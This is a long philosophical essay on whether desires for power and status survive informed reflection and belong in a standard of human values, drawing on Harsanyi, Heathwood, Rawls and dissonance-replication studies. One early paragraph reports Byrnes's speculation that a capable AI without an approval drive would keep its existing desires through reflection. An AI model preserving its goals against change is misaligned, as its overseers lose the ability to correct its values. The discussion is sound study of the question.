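Asking whether people endorse a desire is a less useful test if the endorsement comes from that same desire. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, suspects that it does. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he proposes that human brains have an innate source of reward, which he calls Approval Reward, that makes a person feel good when someone she is dealing with seems pleased with her and bad when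 that person seems displeased. She also feels a little of the same pleasure when she imagines people she admires approving of what she is doing.

Byrnes thinks this one drive leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and pursue status. He thinks it also leads them to follow social norms and take pride in doing so when nobody is watching. He gives the example of someone who saves for three months to buy a car. In his view, she already enjoys her pride in the plan, and perhaps telling her friends about it, even though she seems to be putting up with something unpleasant for a later benefit.

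Byrnes applies the same idea to the desires that people approve of having. We often want sweets and wish we didn't, or dislike homework and wish we liked it. He argues that these wishes also come mostly from Approval Reward, though many people attribute the wish to reason and the craving to human nature. In his view, the desires we endorse are "approximately whatever kinds of desires would impress our friends and idols".

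Suppose Ruth, a nurse, notices that she stays late on the ward partly so her manager will think well of her. She is ashamed of this and wishes she worked only for the patients. On Byrnes's account, her shame comes from the same desire for admiration as the motive she is ashamed of, because the people whose opinion she values don't admire those who want admiration. If an idealising procedure removed this desire, it would remove her vanity, but also much of the shame that made her want to lose it, and perhaps some of the care with which she follows the rules when nobody is checking.

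The drive may also explain why reflection changes people so much. Byrnes expects that reflection would not much alter the basic desires of a capable AI system without anything like Approval Reward. Wanting something generally helps an agent get it, so such a system would have reason to keep its existing desires, and reflection would mainly make it better at satisfying them. If he is right, a person who wanted to rule and felt no need for approval might still want to rule after a thousand years of reflection, and only have become more effective at it.

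In *The Status Game* (2021), the journalist Will Storr describes morality more bleakly, as a game in which people gain standing by displaying virtue. The rules vary between societies but feel like plain facts to the players. If that were the whole truth, reflecting on one's values would be another way of seeking standing. Two people who reflected sincerely among different companions could reach opposite conclusions, and more time for thought would not bring them to agree. For example, a monk who honestly examined his ambition might give it up, while a courtier who did the same might decide to be more open about his.

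It is probably incomplete. Byrnes says that endorsed desires come "mostly (though not exclusively)" from Approval Reward, and he describes a separate reward for sympathy. Ruth may wish she were less vain because she has seen a patient wait for a painkiller while she made herself useful in front of the manager. That reason would hold even if nobody ever found out. Byrnes's theory is also still a hypothesis. It relies on groups of cells in the hypothalamus whose existence he infers, and much of his case is that it would explain many familiar experiences.

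Even if two desires have the same source, a person can lose one and keep the other. Hunger makes people eat both lentils and cake, but they can give up cake and still get hungry. Ruth could keep her need for approval and come to care more about the opinion of people who value kindness. She would then want their respect, and might also want more of it than the other nurses get.

The desire to be feared does seem separable from the others. In an earlier post, *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes distinguishes a drive to feel feared from the drive to feel liked or admired, and he thinks each is much stronger in some people than in others. If the two drives really are distinct, a person could lose the wish to frighten people and keep both her conscience and her wish for respect.

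### What would be left

Full information and reflection would change desires for power as a means the most, but would not always weaken them. The poor man's son in Adam Smith's parable would probably have stayed at home if he had known how little a palace adds to comfort. But a tenant who wants a seat on the housing committee because it decides about repairs is not mistaken about what the seat offers, and better information might make her want it more.

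It is harder to predict whether the desire to control people for its own sake would survive. The experiments on paying for power suggest that many people don't have this desire. Among those who have it, vivid knowledge of what it is like to live under their control would put some off and please others. Nobody has good evidence about the proportions, so it would be rash to assume that the desire would disappear.

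A desire for respect would very likely remain in most people. Learning the facts would narrow it, because few people want praise they know is insincere or undeserved. The survey also suggests that people would be better off if they were less anxious about being respected. But neither point is a reason to stop caring whether anyone thinks well of them. If Byrnes is even partly right, a person who stopped caring would have changed in many other ways, and not obviously for the better.

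The wish to be superior to others is the least settled case. People would lose part of it if they learned that beating a rival brings neither security nor lasting relief. The rest doesn't depend on a false belief, and knowing that only one person can come first doesn't stop anyone from wanting to be that person. But many people would prefer not to have this wish, and for them it would fail the test of endorsement. Whether they would prefer that after long reflection may depend on whom they reflected with.

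## Should desires for power and status count in a standard of human values?

Even if some desires for power and status would survive full information and reflection, they may not belong in a standard for weighing many people's interests. Harsanyi recognises two standards for judging a person's choices: her own real interests, as her informed preferences define them, and other people's morally protected interests. As de Vita points out in *Individual preferences and social justice*, we can show that something is good for a person without showing what claim it gives her on anyone else.

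### What is good for the person who wants them

Many desire theorists count only some of a person's desires towards her good, such as those about her own life. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, rejects nearly all such limits. He argues that if a fan longs for his team to win, the victory is good for the fan, even though the desire isn't about his own life. By the same reasoning, if a man longs to see his rival demoted, the man benefits when it happens.

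Heathwood still counts getting what you want as good for you only if you are attracted to it, not merely disposed to pursue it. One of his examples, from the philosopher Warren Quinn, is a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. In one sense he wants to turn the radios on, but doing so doesn't appeal to him, so Heathwood thinks that succeeding does him no good. He explains a smoker's first month without cigarettes in a similar way. The smoker chooses not to smoke, and in that sense gets what he most wants all month. But cigarettes attract him and abstaining doesn't, so he has a bad month.

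Ambition can resemble the state of the man with the radios. Suppose a lawyer applies for every promotion because she has always done so, and feels nothing when she gets one. On Heathwood's view, the promotions are not good for her in themselves, though they would be for a colleague who longed for them. Similarly, in the experiments on paying for power, someone who pays to set a stranger's income is at least disposed to pursue that power. But whether having it is good for her depends on whether it attracts her, and the payment alone isn't enough to tell.

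Heathwood considers the objection that this leaves out too much. The objector describes a perfectly calm being that plays chess in order to win, although nothing appeals to it, and claims that things go better for it when it wins. Heathwood suspects that people who agree are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. A being with no feelings would win as the chess computer Deep Blue did, and would not mind losing. His reply seems right about a computer, but less obviously right about a conscientious minister who spends thirty years on a reform without enjoying any of it and then sees it fail. Heathwood could say that she must have cared about the reform in the way that matters, but then his distinction is harder to apply to people than to radios and chess computers.

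He also counts actual desires, not informed ones. But an informed-preference theorist could use the distinction to ask whether a fully informed person would be attracted to power or only determined to get it.

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, takes the narrower view that only happiness is good in itself and that people want status because it makes them happier. He cites a newspaper report about a man in Tianjin who earned little more than 600 yuan a month and bought a mobile phone for over 9,000. To pay for it, the man half-starved himself for more than four months and borrowed from relatives. He had no practical need for the phone, and he fainted while cycling from house to house to show it to his friends. Ng thinks that even if the man hadn't fainted, the pleasure of showing off would not have made up for the hunger.

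Heathwood could agree that the man lost on balance, since hunger frustrates strong desires, and still count his friends' admiration as a benefit. Heathwood and Ng differ more over someone who knows all the facts and would rather be admired than happy. Ng calls that preference irrational because he defines as irrational any preference that departs from a person's own happiness for reasons other than ignorance or concern for others. A desire theorist has no reason to accept this definition and can say that admiration is better for such a person than happiness would be.

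### Counting every informed preference

The simplest social standard would count every informed desire for power or status in proportion to its strength. Its starting point is an essay by Harsanyi, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). His principle of preference autonomy holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate test of what is good or bad for her. He builds social utility, his measure of how well a society is doing, from people's preferences after correcting them for errors.

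The principle is attractive because it stops officials from favouring the tastes they approve of. De Vita, who rejects it, illustrates this with an official who can give a basket of goods to one of two people in similar circumstances. Under the principle, she can't refuse one of them just because she disapproves of his drinking. Similarly, an official who found ambition vulgar couldn't give less to ambitious people for that reason.

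Harsanyi thinks society should give higher priority to desires that people feel intensely, and he treats willingness to take risks as a sign of intensity. If a man pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000, he must value the win about a thousand times as much as he minds losing the $5, although the prize is only 200 times the stake. Harsanyi would also give high priority to the education of someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government that has barred him from university.

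But the despot may have risked his life as well. Suppose he seized power in a coup that he thought had one chance in five of succeeding, and expected to die if it failed. By Harsanyi's reasoning, he valued ruling at least four times as much as he valued staying alive without it. If only the strength of a desire matters, there is a strong case for counting his desire to rule too.

Suppose a standard counts desires for rank by their strength, and Ana, Marek and a third colleague, Clara, hold the three ranks in their department. First place is worth +1, second place 0 and third place −1. The value of each person's rank is multiplied by how much that person cares about it, and the results are added to give the total. Each person also spends 2 units of effort on competing, so the contest uses up 6 units whoever wins.

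| Order from first to last | If all care equally (1 each) | If Ana cares 5 and the others 1 | The same, less 6 for competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Marek, Clara | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 5 + 0 − 1 = 4 | −2 |
| Marek, Ana, Clara | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | −6 |
| Marek, Clara, Ana | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 | −10 |

When everyone cares equally, no order is better than any other, and competing only loses 6 units. When Ana cares five times as much as the others, putting her first adds 4 and putting her last subtracts 4. In general, the total before costs is how much the person in first place cares minus how much the person in last place cares. So a standard that maximises the total puts the person who cares most about rank at the top and the person who cares least at the bottom. Marek could overtake Ana by working himself up until he cared six times as much as Clara, because putting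 him first and Clara last would then add 5.

Clara's place at the bottom should cause more concern than Ana's at the top. De Vita, drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster, observes that people often don't form preferences for things they can't expect to have. His example is a boy in north-eastern Brazil who has to work and may well rank more income above going to school. If the department has ignored Clara for twenty years, she may have stopped caring about her status, and the calculation would then keep her at the bottom.

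The figures depend on assumptions that could be wrong. If last place hurt three times as much as first place pleased, the ranking would lose 2 units even when everyone cared equally and nobody competed. And if Ana and her colleagues competed by teaching better, their students might gain more than the 6 units of effort. That would be a good reason to allow the contest, but it would rest on the students' interest, not Ana's wish to win. Finally, nobody can simply hand out status, since a planner could give Ana a title but not her colleagues' admiration.

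Counting every preference can also penalise people for being fair. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, discusses an example from Allan Gibbard in which Iago wants a whole cake and Desdemona wants them to have half each because that is fair. A compromise halfway between their first choices gives Iago three-quarters. If Desdemona then accepts the compromise as fair and comes to prefer it, the next one leaves her an eighth of the cake, and the one after that a sixteenth. Under the same method, someone who wants to be the permanent head of a committee would run it three-quarters of the time if her colleague wanted them to take turns.

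A defender can answer by giving less importance to the strength of desires. Sen and Williams point out that a thing could matter only if someone desires it, without its importance depending on how strongly they desire it. If everyone's wish for high rank had the same weight, the total would always be zero before costs, and Ana would gain nothing from craving rank more. One drawback they mention is that something might matter a great deal while someone wanted it very slightly, then stop mattering once the wish disappeared.

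It is also hard to ignore the strength of a desire only when the desire is for rank. Most people think that someone in agony has a stronger claim to a doctor's time than someone with an itch. De Vita raises the same problem about expensive tastes, with an example adapted from Kenneth Arrow. One man is satisfied with water and soybean flour, while another is miserable without fine wine. To decide whether the second man may reasonably claim more money, we need a standard that neither man's preferences provide. Ana's craving for first place is also an expensive taste, because satisfying it would burden her colleagues.

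### Leaving out hostile desires

Harsanyi doesn't count every informed preference. In the 1982 essay, he excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from social utility, even those that would survive correction. He argues that our moral commitments to one another rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of malice. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", because the hostile part of it is excluded.

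Heathwood finds it unclear whether Harsanyi means that satisfying a malicious desire isn't good for the malicious person, or only that society should ignore it. The essay mentions only the social total, which suggests the second reading.

De Vita asks how Harsanyi can exclude these preferences without giving up preference autonomy. If a person's own wants are the ultimate test, a theorist who discards some of them seems to be using another test. Harsanyi doesn't have a complete criterion for deciding which to exclude. He says that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests but gave no clear way to tell them apart. A satisfactory theory of the difference, Harsanyi says, would be a major step forward.

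Without the exclusion, the victims' interests would usually still outweigh the sadists', but the enjoyment of a stadium full of people watching one man's humiliation might outweigh his interests. Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill handles this case better. It is also consistent with preference autonomy as he states it, because that principle concerns what is good for each person and doesn't require a society to provide all of it.

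The political theorist Robert Goodin suggests another answer to de Vita: people often remove such preferences themselves. Sobel quotes his claim that collective decisions by their nature induce people "to launder systematically their own preferences" and to turn only a few of them into political demands. Ana can hardly tell an appointments committee that she wants a promotion so that she can look down on Marek. If she leaves that reason out, the committee doesn't override her wishes by ignoring it. But she may leave it out only because it would sound bad, and still want the promotion for that reason.

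Sobel would let people make this selection deliberately. Under his autonomy principle, each informed person decides which of her concerns should receive her share of the weight in a moral decision, knowing how the procedure will combine them with other people's. Desdemona could then put forward her appetite for cake, because the procedure would already account for fairness. Sobel adds that someone whose goal is to achieve something without help would not put that goal forward. This applies to many ambitious people, such as a chess player who wants to beat her opponents and would be insulted if the organisers arranged it for her.

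The principle gives less protection against people like Iago. A would-be despot could devote his whole share of influence to his wish to rule. That wish would still count, although the strength of his craving would not make his share any larger than anyone else's.

### Is wanting to outrank someone malicious?

Harsanyi does not list rivalry or the love of power among the antisocial preferences he excludes, and in his 1992 paper he objects to status seeking only when it crowds out better things. So the exclusion does not cover the desire for respect. Whether it covers the desire to rank above someone else depends on whether that desire is a form of malice or envy.

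Suppose a runner's strongest rival breaks his leg the day before a race. A malicious runner would be delighted even if she weren't competing, because she wants him to suffer. Runners who don't want him to suffer could still react differently. One might be disappointed because she had wanted to beat him at his best. Another, who cares only about coming first, might be sorry for him but content with an easier race.

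The runner who just wants to come first still has a dangerous desire, since she can satisfy it by slowing others down as well as by running faster. In the department, Ana would rise above Marek if she did better work or if his laboratory burned down. A pure desire for rank gives her no reason to prefer one to the other, so she has to rely on her other values to keep her from sabotage. But being outranked isn't always a loss. If Marek doesn't care who heads the department, he loses nothing when Ana gets the post except whatever pay or influence comes with it.

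So wanting to outrank people isn't malicious in itself, but Harsanyi's argument from goodwill still seems to apply to it. Goodwill towards Ana gives her colleagues a reason to want her to be respected and happy in her work. If it also gave them a reason to want her to outrank Marek, goodwill towards Marek would give them an equal reason to want him to outrank her. For colleagues who care about both, the two reasons would cancel out.

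The love of power can be free of malice too. A ruler might wish his subjects well and enjoy deciding where they live and whom they marry. A standard that excluded sadism and envy would still count his desire, even though satisfying it would take away his subjects' freedom to control their own lives. Harsanyi lists the desire for this freedom among the basic desires that people share.

### Preferences about what other people get

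The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed an exclusion that would cover the benevolent ruler. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what one has or does oneself, from external preferences, which are about the goods and opportunities other people get. He thought counting external preferences would deny people equal treatment. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers benefit from other people's votes as well as their own. Harsanyi eventually adopted a similar exclusion for social utility.

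Ng uses an example to show how double counting can change a decision. One person cares only about his own happiness, and another cares about her own happiness plus half of his.

| Outcome | His happiness | Her happiness | Total happiness | Total of their preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 + (7 + 1) = 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 + (2 + 3) = 11 |

Outcome x contains more happiness, but adding up preferences favours y, only because it counts the man's happiness one and a half times. Ill will distorts the total in the opposite direction. If the woman resented him and subtracted half his happiness from her own score, the total would count only half his happiness.

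Ana's wish to outrank Marek similarly combines a wish for high standing with a wish for Marek to have less of it. When Anderson and Hildreth asked people to choose between imaginary groups, comparison with others accounted for about half the weight in their choices. A standard that excluded external preferences could drop the part about Marek and keep Ana's wish for respect.

Ng would count some of the feelings people have about others. He distinguishes being concerned about someone, which can affect a person's choices without affecting her happiness, from minding what happens to him, which does affect her happiness. He thinks only minding should count. Suppose one of two people has to die, and they are alike except that one has no close friends while the other has many relatives who would grieve. Most people would hope the second survives, and Ng sees no double counting in this, because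 the relatives' grief is additional suffering.

But if unhappiness about other people counts, so does envy whenever it makes someone unhappy. Ana's wish to outrank Marek would be ignored if she felt little distress over it but counted if it made her miserable, which again favours the person with the stronger craving. Ng concedes that practical difficulties and bad side effects may force us to disregard many external preferences that do affect people's happiness. Sen and Williams report that the economist James Mirrlees suggested ignoring some of these effects when a person "could just decide not to be unhappy" about what someone else does. But few people can do that, least of all about a rival. A better reply is that counting Ana's misery doesn't settle what anyone should do about it. A friend's sympathy or a transfer to another group might relieve it as well as demoting Marek would, and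 he would lose nothing.

It can also be hard to tell whether a preference is external. Ana's wish to be head of department is about her own career, but only one person can be head, so her wish can be met only if Marek doesn't get the job. If every preference that implies something about other people were external, even the wish to win a game of chess would be. A more workable rule would exclude only preferences about what happens to others for its own sake. Ana's wish for the job's work and pay would then still count, but any wish to have Marek beneath her would not.

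Dworkin's distinction is more useful for power than for status. Sen and Williams imagine a man who would rather not read a certain book but wants even more strongly for a particular woman not to read it. They argue that the stronger desire need not count for more, because it is about what she reads. A ruler's desire to decide where his subjects live is likewise about their lives, so it can be excluded even if he means well.

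### Standing that everyone can have

A standard could count only those forms of power and status that everyone can have at once, instead of excluding desires one by one. John Rawls took this approach to status. He included the social bases of self-respect among the primary goods, the things people have reason to want whatever else they want. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he observed that if people's standing depended on their relative wealth, each person's gain would be someone else's loss. He proposed to base self-respect on the equal rights of citizens, which one person can have without taking them from another.

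In *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love* (2008), Frederick Neuhouser finds support for a similar idea in Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Rousseau blamed many of society's evils on *amour-propre*, people's concern for their standing in the eyes of others. Neuhouser argues that this concern is always comparative but need not be a wish for superiority, since a person can also want others to recognise her as their equal. It does most harm when it is inflamed and people are satisfied only by standing above others. Neuhouser reads Rousseau as holding that upbringing and political institutions can direct it towards forms that everyone can satisfy.

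Everyone can also share some forms of power. All the tenants in a building can control their own flats and have one vote each on the repairs committee, but they can't all have the final say. This approach would count a tenant's wish for a vote but not her wish to overrule her neighbours.

The obvious objection is that equal respect isn't what ambitious people want. A pianist who longs for an audience to admire her playing won't be satisfied by the respect she shares with every other citizen, because admiration depends on what a person does.

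Rawls's partial answer was that people can belong to many groups and find others in them who value what they do. The pianist may be admired at her local concerts and her neighbour for the vegetables he grows, and neither has to be the best in the country. This gives many people some distinction, but it doesn't guarantee distinction to everyone, and it can't satisfy someone who insists on being first in a field that others care about just as much.

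Such people may still agree that they want an open competition. A standard can count that shared wish, as Yudkowsky's coherence rule would, without counting anyone's wish to come first. Suppose Ana, Marek and Clara found that they each put 2 units of effort into their competition and that the same person usually won. They might all agree to limit how much effort anyone could put in, and could save up to 6 units in total without changing their ranking.

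This approach has the best case of the four. It keeps the wishes for respect and for control over one's own life, and it doesn't reward anyone for craving rank. But it depends on a judgment that people's claims on one another should be compatible, and someone who values excellence or domination above fairness could reject that judgment without making a factual mistake. The approach can also leave Ana worse off, because it ignores any real benefit she would get from beating Marek.

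Ignoring Ana's wish doesn't require forbidding her to pursue it. Harsanyi makes a similar distinction about self-destructive behaviour. He feels no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, but he doesn't think he has the right to use force to stop the man from drinking. Ana's colleagues could likewise refuse to help her outrank Marek and still let her try. They would have better grounds for stopping her if she wanted to control Marek's life, because he could then object on his own behalf.

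## How does self-justification distort what people say they want?

When friends ask Ana why she is applying to be head of department, she talks about the work and doesn't mention Marek. They would hear the same answer whether she is hiding a motive she knows she has or believes what she says. They would also hear it if she applied only to beat him, but has since defended the application so often that she now wants the work.

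Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If Ana is hiding her motive, she might admit it to someone who promised to keep it secret. If she has misread her motive, secrecy won't help, but her behaviour might reveal it, for example if she lost interest as soon as Marek withdrew. If her wants have changed, her answer is true, and we have to decide whether the old want or the new one should count.

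Psychologists have fairly good evidence that people hide a wish for status. The evidence that people deceive themselves about their motives is more indirect. The best-known experiment on how people's wants change to favour what they have already done failed to replicate in its largest test, in 2024.

### Hiding a wish for status

In six studies reported in *Status Is a Four-Letter Word* (Kim and Pettit, 2015), participants consistently said that they strove for status less than other people did.

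Suppose everyone in an office rates her own striving for status at 3 out of 7 and her colleagues' at 5. The same group then averages 3 by its members' ratings of themselves and 5 by their ratings of each other, so the ratings can't all be right. But this doesn't show which figure is wrong. Someone who sees her colleagues angling for invitations may overestimate how much they care about status, or she may fail to notice her own angling.

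The gap narrowed only among participants who cared less about the impression they made or were less able to manage it, which is the better evidence that people hide their striving for status. An honest mistake would not obviously depend on either. People who care little about impressions probably strive less for status, if anything, so their smaller gap is striking. Kim and Pettit conclude that striving for status carries a stigma and that people actively conceal it. But the gap did not close, so people may also be misjudging themselves or one another.

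People have a practical reason to hide their wish for status. According to a Forbes excerpt in NYU Stern's *Prof. Nathan Pettit discusses his research on status-seeking*, most people dislike those who openly crave status, so blatant status-seeking defeats its own purpose. Pettit adds that "we don't admit to ourselves" that others dislike it. This doesn't quite fit with deliberate concealment, and suggests that people may not be fully aware they are hiding the wish.

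These studies are about status, and people may hide a wish for power more, or less, than a wish for status. Whether people overstate or understate such wishes probably also depends on the audience. A nurse applying to run a ward may play down her ambition, while a graduate applying to an investment bank may exaggerate his.

### Believing the flattering account

A politician who says she wants office to serve may be hiding other motives without knowing it. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers offered an evolutionary explanation for such cases in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011). Liars risk giving themselves away because they are nervous and have to work to suppress the truth and keep a false story straight. People who believe the story avoid these problems, and others tend to punish an honest mistake less than a lie. So natural selection could have favoured people who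 misjudge themselves in ways that help them persuade others.

On this view, the politician may never have looked for the truth, so she needn't know it even unconsciously. She often recalls the constituents she helped, and seldom thinks about how she felt when she lost her post as a committee chair.

If von Hippel and Trivers are right, people should flatter themselves more when they have somebody to convince. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). Their participants took an intelligence test, and some then learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. These participants became more confident about their own results, and confidence made people more persuasive. This directly supports the central claim, but only for beliefs about a test score. It is harder to tell whether a candidate deceives herself about why she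 wants office, because her account of her motives can't be compared with an objective score.

One objection is that people are poor at catching liars. In a 2006 review of experiments, Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly told lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If liars seldom get caught, people gain little by deceiving themselves. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that most of these experiments involve strangers with little at stake, and that people who know each other and can ask questions should do better. Their reply is plausible, but the hypothesis then depends on a skill that laboratory studies have rarely measured.

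Robert Kurzban objects to the term "self-deception". He thinks the mind has many parts that hold different information, and that the part that talks to other people may hold a flattering version without any deception taking place. The distinction matters for psychology but makes little difference to someone running a survey, because the politician's sincere answer would be wrong either way.

Byrnes once proposed that people partly choose which desires to treat as part of themselves, and tend to choose so that they think well of themselves and the people they admire would think well of them too. *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring* compares a food snob, who says she loves fine chocolate, with a dieter, who says she has an urge to eat it. He thought both were describing the same kind of signal in the brain, but the snob treats it as part of herself and the dieter treats it as an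 intrusion. On this account, people dismiss motives as mere urges when the people they admire would disapprove of them. Since people also admire sincerity, the same process would lead them to deny that they do this.

In May 2026, Byrnes marked this argument as one he no longer endorses. He now refers readers to *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self* (2024), where he argues that a motive feels like a person's own when the person likes to think of themselves in connection with its object. A dieter can like the thought of chocolate but dislike the thought of herself as someone who wants it. This version doesn't obviously need the claim that people sort their motives to protect their self-esteem. But Byrnes still thinks much of a person's sense of self comes from imagining how she looks to others, which he attributes to the approval drive. The sorting remains a conjecture, which he illustrates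 with everyday examples.

### What misreading does to a test of endorsement

If approval affects which desires people call their own, whether they endorse a desire may depend on the company they keep, as with the monk and the courtier who examined their ambition. The monk may have good reasons for disowning his, such as having seen a domineering brother drive half the monks away. But if he says only that he wishes he weren't ambitious, nobody can tell whether his reasons or his company persuaded him.

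People can also endorse a desire they don't have. If someone asks the politician whether she is glad she wants to serve, she will say yes, and her wish to rule won't come up. Yudkowsky's imagined machine avoids this mistake by looking inside Fred's mind for his real motive. An informed-preference account also avoids it in theory, because a fully informed person would know her own motives, but knowing his own motives wouldn't necessarily change the monk's mind.

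### Arguing for something and coming to favour it

What people want can also change to fit what they have done. Leon Festinger proposed in his theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) that people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict with each other or with their actions, and that they try to relieve it. For example, a man who believes in equality but has taken a job giving orders might decide that somebody has to be in charge. If this happens often, the preferences people report after years in a position may partly be justifications for having accepted it.

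The usual test is the induced-compliance experiment, in which researchers get students to write in favour of a policy they oppose, ordering some to do it and reminding others that they can refuse. Students who follow an order have an excuse for what they wrote, so the theory predicts that those who feel free to refuse will change their minds more. Croyle and Cooper found a very large difference in 1983, of 2.4 standard deviations, but they had only ten students in each group.

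Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a modified version with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Reviewers approved the design and the main analyses before the researchers collected any data. In most laboratories, students gave their opinions on various university policies at least a week beforehand. They later read that a committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and needed arguments in favour of it. (Two laboratories used a different policy.)

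The experimenter told one group to begin writing, but reminded a second group that the task was voluntary and asked them to agree to it and sign a form. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for future committees to look into. The students had up to five minutes to write, and then rated on a scale from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with raising fees. After exclusions, the main comparison covered 3,822 students. The table gives the averages.

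| | Argued for higher fees, free to refuse | Argued for higher fees, told to | Wrote about other topics, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for higher fees afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

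Students who were told they could refuse felt freer, by about two points, but this made no difference to their opinions. The estimated effect of choice on their support for higher fees was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The researchers had planned for an effect of 0.20, well above that range. Arguing for higher fees did make students more favourable to them. Those who did so freely ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable than those who wrote about other topics, though they still opposed the rise.

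The lack of an effect of choice counts against self-justification in particular. Students who obeyed an instruction had less to justify than students who agreed to a request, yet their opinions moved just as far. Perhaps spending a few minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees made the fees seem slightly less bad. Vaidis and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

As evidence for dissonance, the researchers note that arguing for higher fees made students more uncomfortable and conflicted. But among students who had freely argued for higher fees, those who felt worse supported higher fees less afterwards, and adjusting for discomfort did not shrink the effect of writing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort pushed them to change their minds, although the researchers caution that they didn't design the study to test this. In the Association for Psychological Science's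 *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says the effect of writing "tends to support the core hypothesis of cognitive dissonance theory". This seems to overstate the evidence, since students who had simply persuaded themselves would have shown the same effect.

### The dispute over the result

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, who defend the theory, objected that the students who were told to write still felt moderately free. Their average of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so both groups may have felt enough dissonance to change their minds. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept that this figure is higher than in most earlier studies. But they found nine with even higher figures for the same kind of group, and researchers had interpreted those results as supporting the theory.

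This is the critics' best objection, and the reply doesn't fully answer it. If attitude change increases with felt freedom, a two-point difference in felt freedom should have had a detectable effect in a sample this large. But if dissonance takes full effect once felt freedom passes some threshold, both groups could have been above it. Sleegers and colleagues point out that researchers have never agreed on which account is right.

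Other critics, Pauer and colleagues, reanalysed the data and found that among students who argued for higher fees, those who felt freer changed their opinions more. Sleegers and colleagues reply that students with strong opinions may have felt less free to write against them and been less likely to change them. The reanalysis also found the opposite pattern among students who wrote about other topics, which the theory doesn't explain.

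Another suggestion was that the short unrelated task at the start of each session had weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues reply that people are almost always busy with something, such as washing dishes, so an effect this easy to disrupt would rarely occur in daily life.

The researchers don't claim to have disproved the theory, but they argue that the earlier research gives little reason to doubt their result. They identified 104 studies that used this kind of essay task and varied how much choice people had. Apart from their own, the studies averaged about 17 participants per group, and none had registered its plans in advance. Detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, a typical size in social psychology, would take 86 people per group, more than any earlier study had. When studies are this small and journals prefer positive results, even many successful studies are weak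 evidence for the theory.

### Cults, conscripts and fraternities

Some of the best-known evidence for dissonance comes from a field study, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Riecken and Schachter. It describes followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, who expected a flood to devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers to rescue them. According to the book, when neither came, the group kept its faith and began seeking converts.

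Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, uses newly unsealed archives to argue that this account is false. He says the group had sought converts well before the date, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the group dissolved. He also accuses the researchers, who had joined the group undercover, of inventing psychic messages and influencing events. If Kelly is right, the case can't support the theory, but it doesn't refute it either, because Festinger and his colleagues expected belief to grow stronger only under certain conditions, including support from fellow believers.

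The commentary *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* combines such archival work with studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing. It concludes that people who are forced into something, or who suffer for it, don't generally come to justify it. In a classic laboratory experiment, as Sapiens describes it, people who went through a more severe initiation liked a dull discussion group more, supposedly because they needed to justify what they had endured. The commentary contradicts this result, reporting that hazing in actual fraternities doesn't predict greater solidarity.

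The conscripts are a weaker test. They had an obvious excuse for serving, since the army forced them to, so the version of the theory that depends on free choice wouldn't predict much change in them. People who volunteered for command and then disliked it would be a better comparison for ambition.

### Choosing something and liking it more

In free-choice experiments, people rate several things, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen thing higher than before and the rejected one lower. Researchers long took this as evidence that people justify their choices by changing their preferences.

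Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) showed that the same pattern can appear even when nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, so a person may like one of two equally rated things more, and her choice between them gives further information about which one.

Suppose a hundred people each rate two committee posts at 5, but each person really likes one post at 6 and the other at 4. They then choose, and everybody picks the post she likes more. If the errors in the second ratings average out to zero, the chosen posts will average 6 and the rejected ones 4. A gap of two points has appeared although nobody has changed her mind. If people choose the post they like more with probability *p*, and the real difference in liking is *g*, the expected gap is:

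apparent change = *g* × (2*p* − 1)

With *g* = 2 and *p* = 0.8, this gives 1.2 points. The gap disappears only if people choose at random (*p* = 0.5) or really do like both posts equally (*g* = 0).

Chen and Risen confirmed the problem by having some participants rate everything twice before choosing. Their ratings of the items they later chose rose from the first round to the second, before they had any choice to justify.

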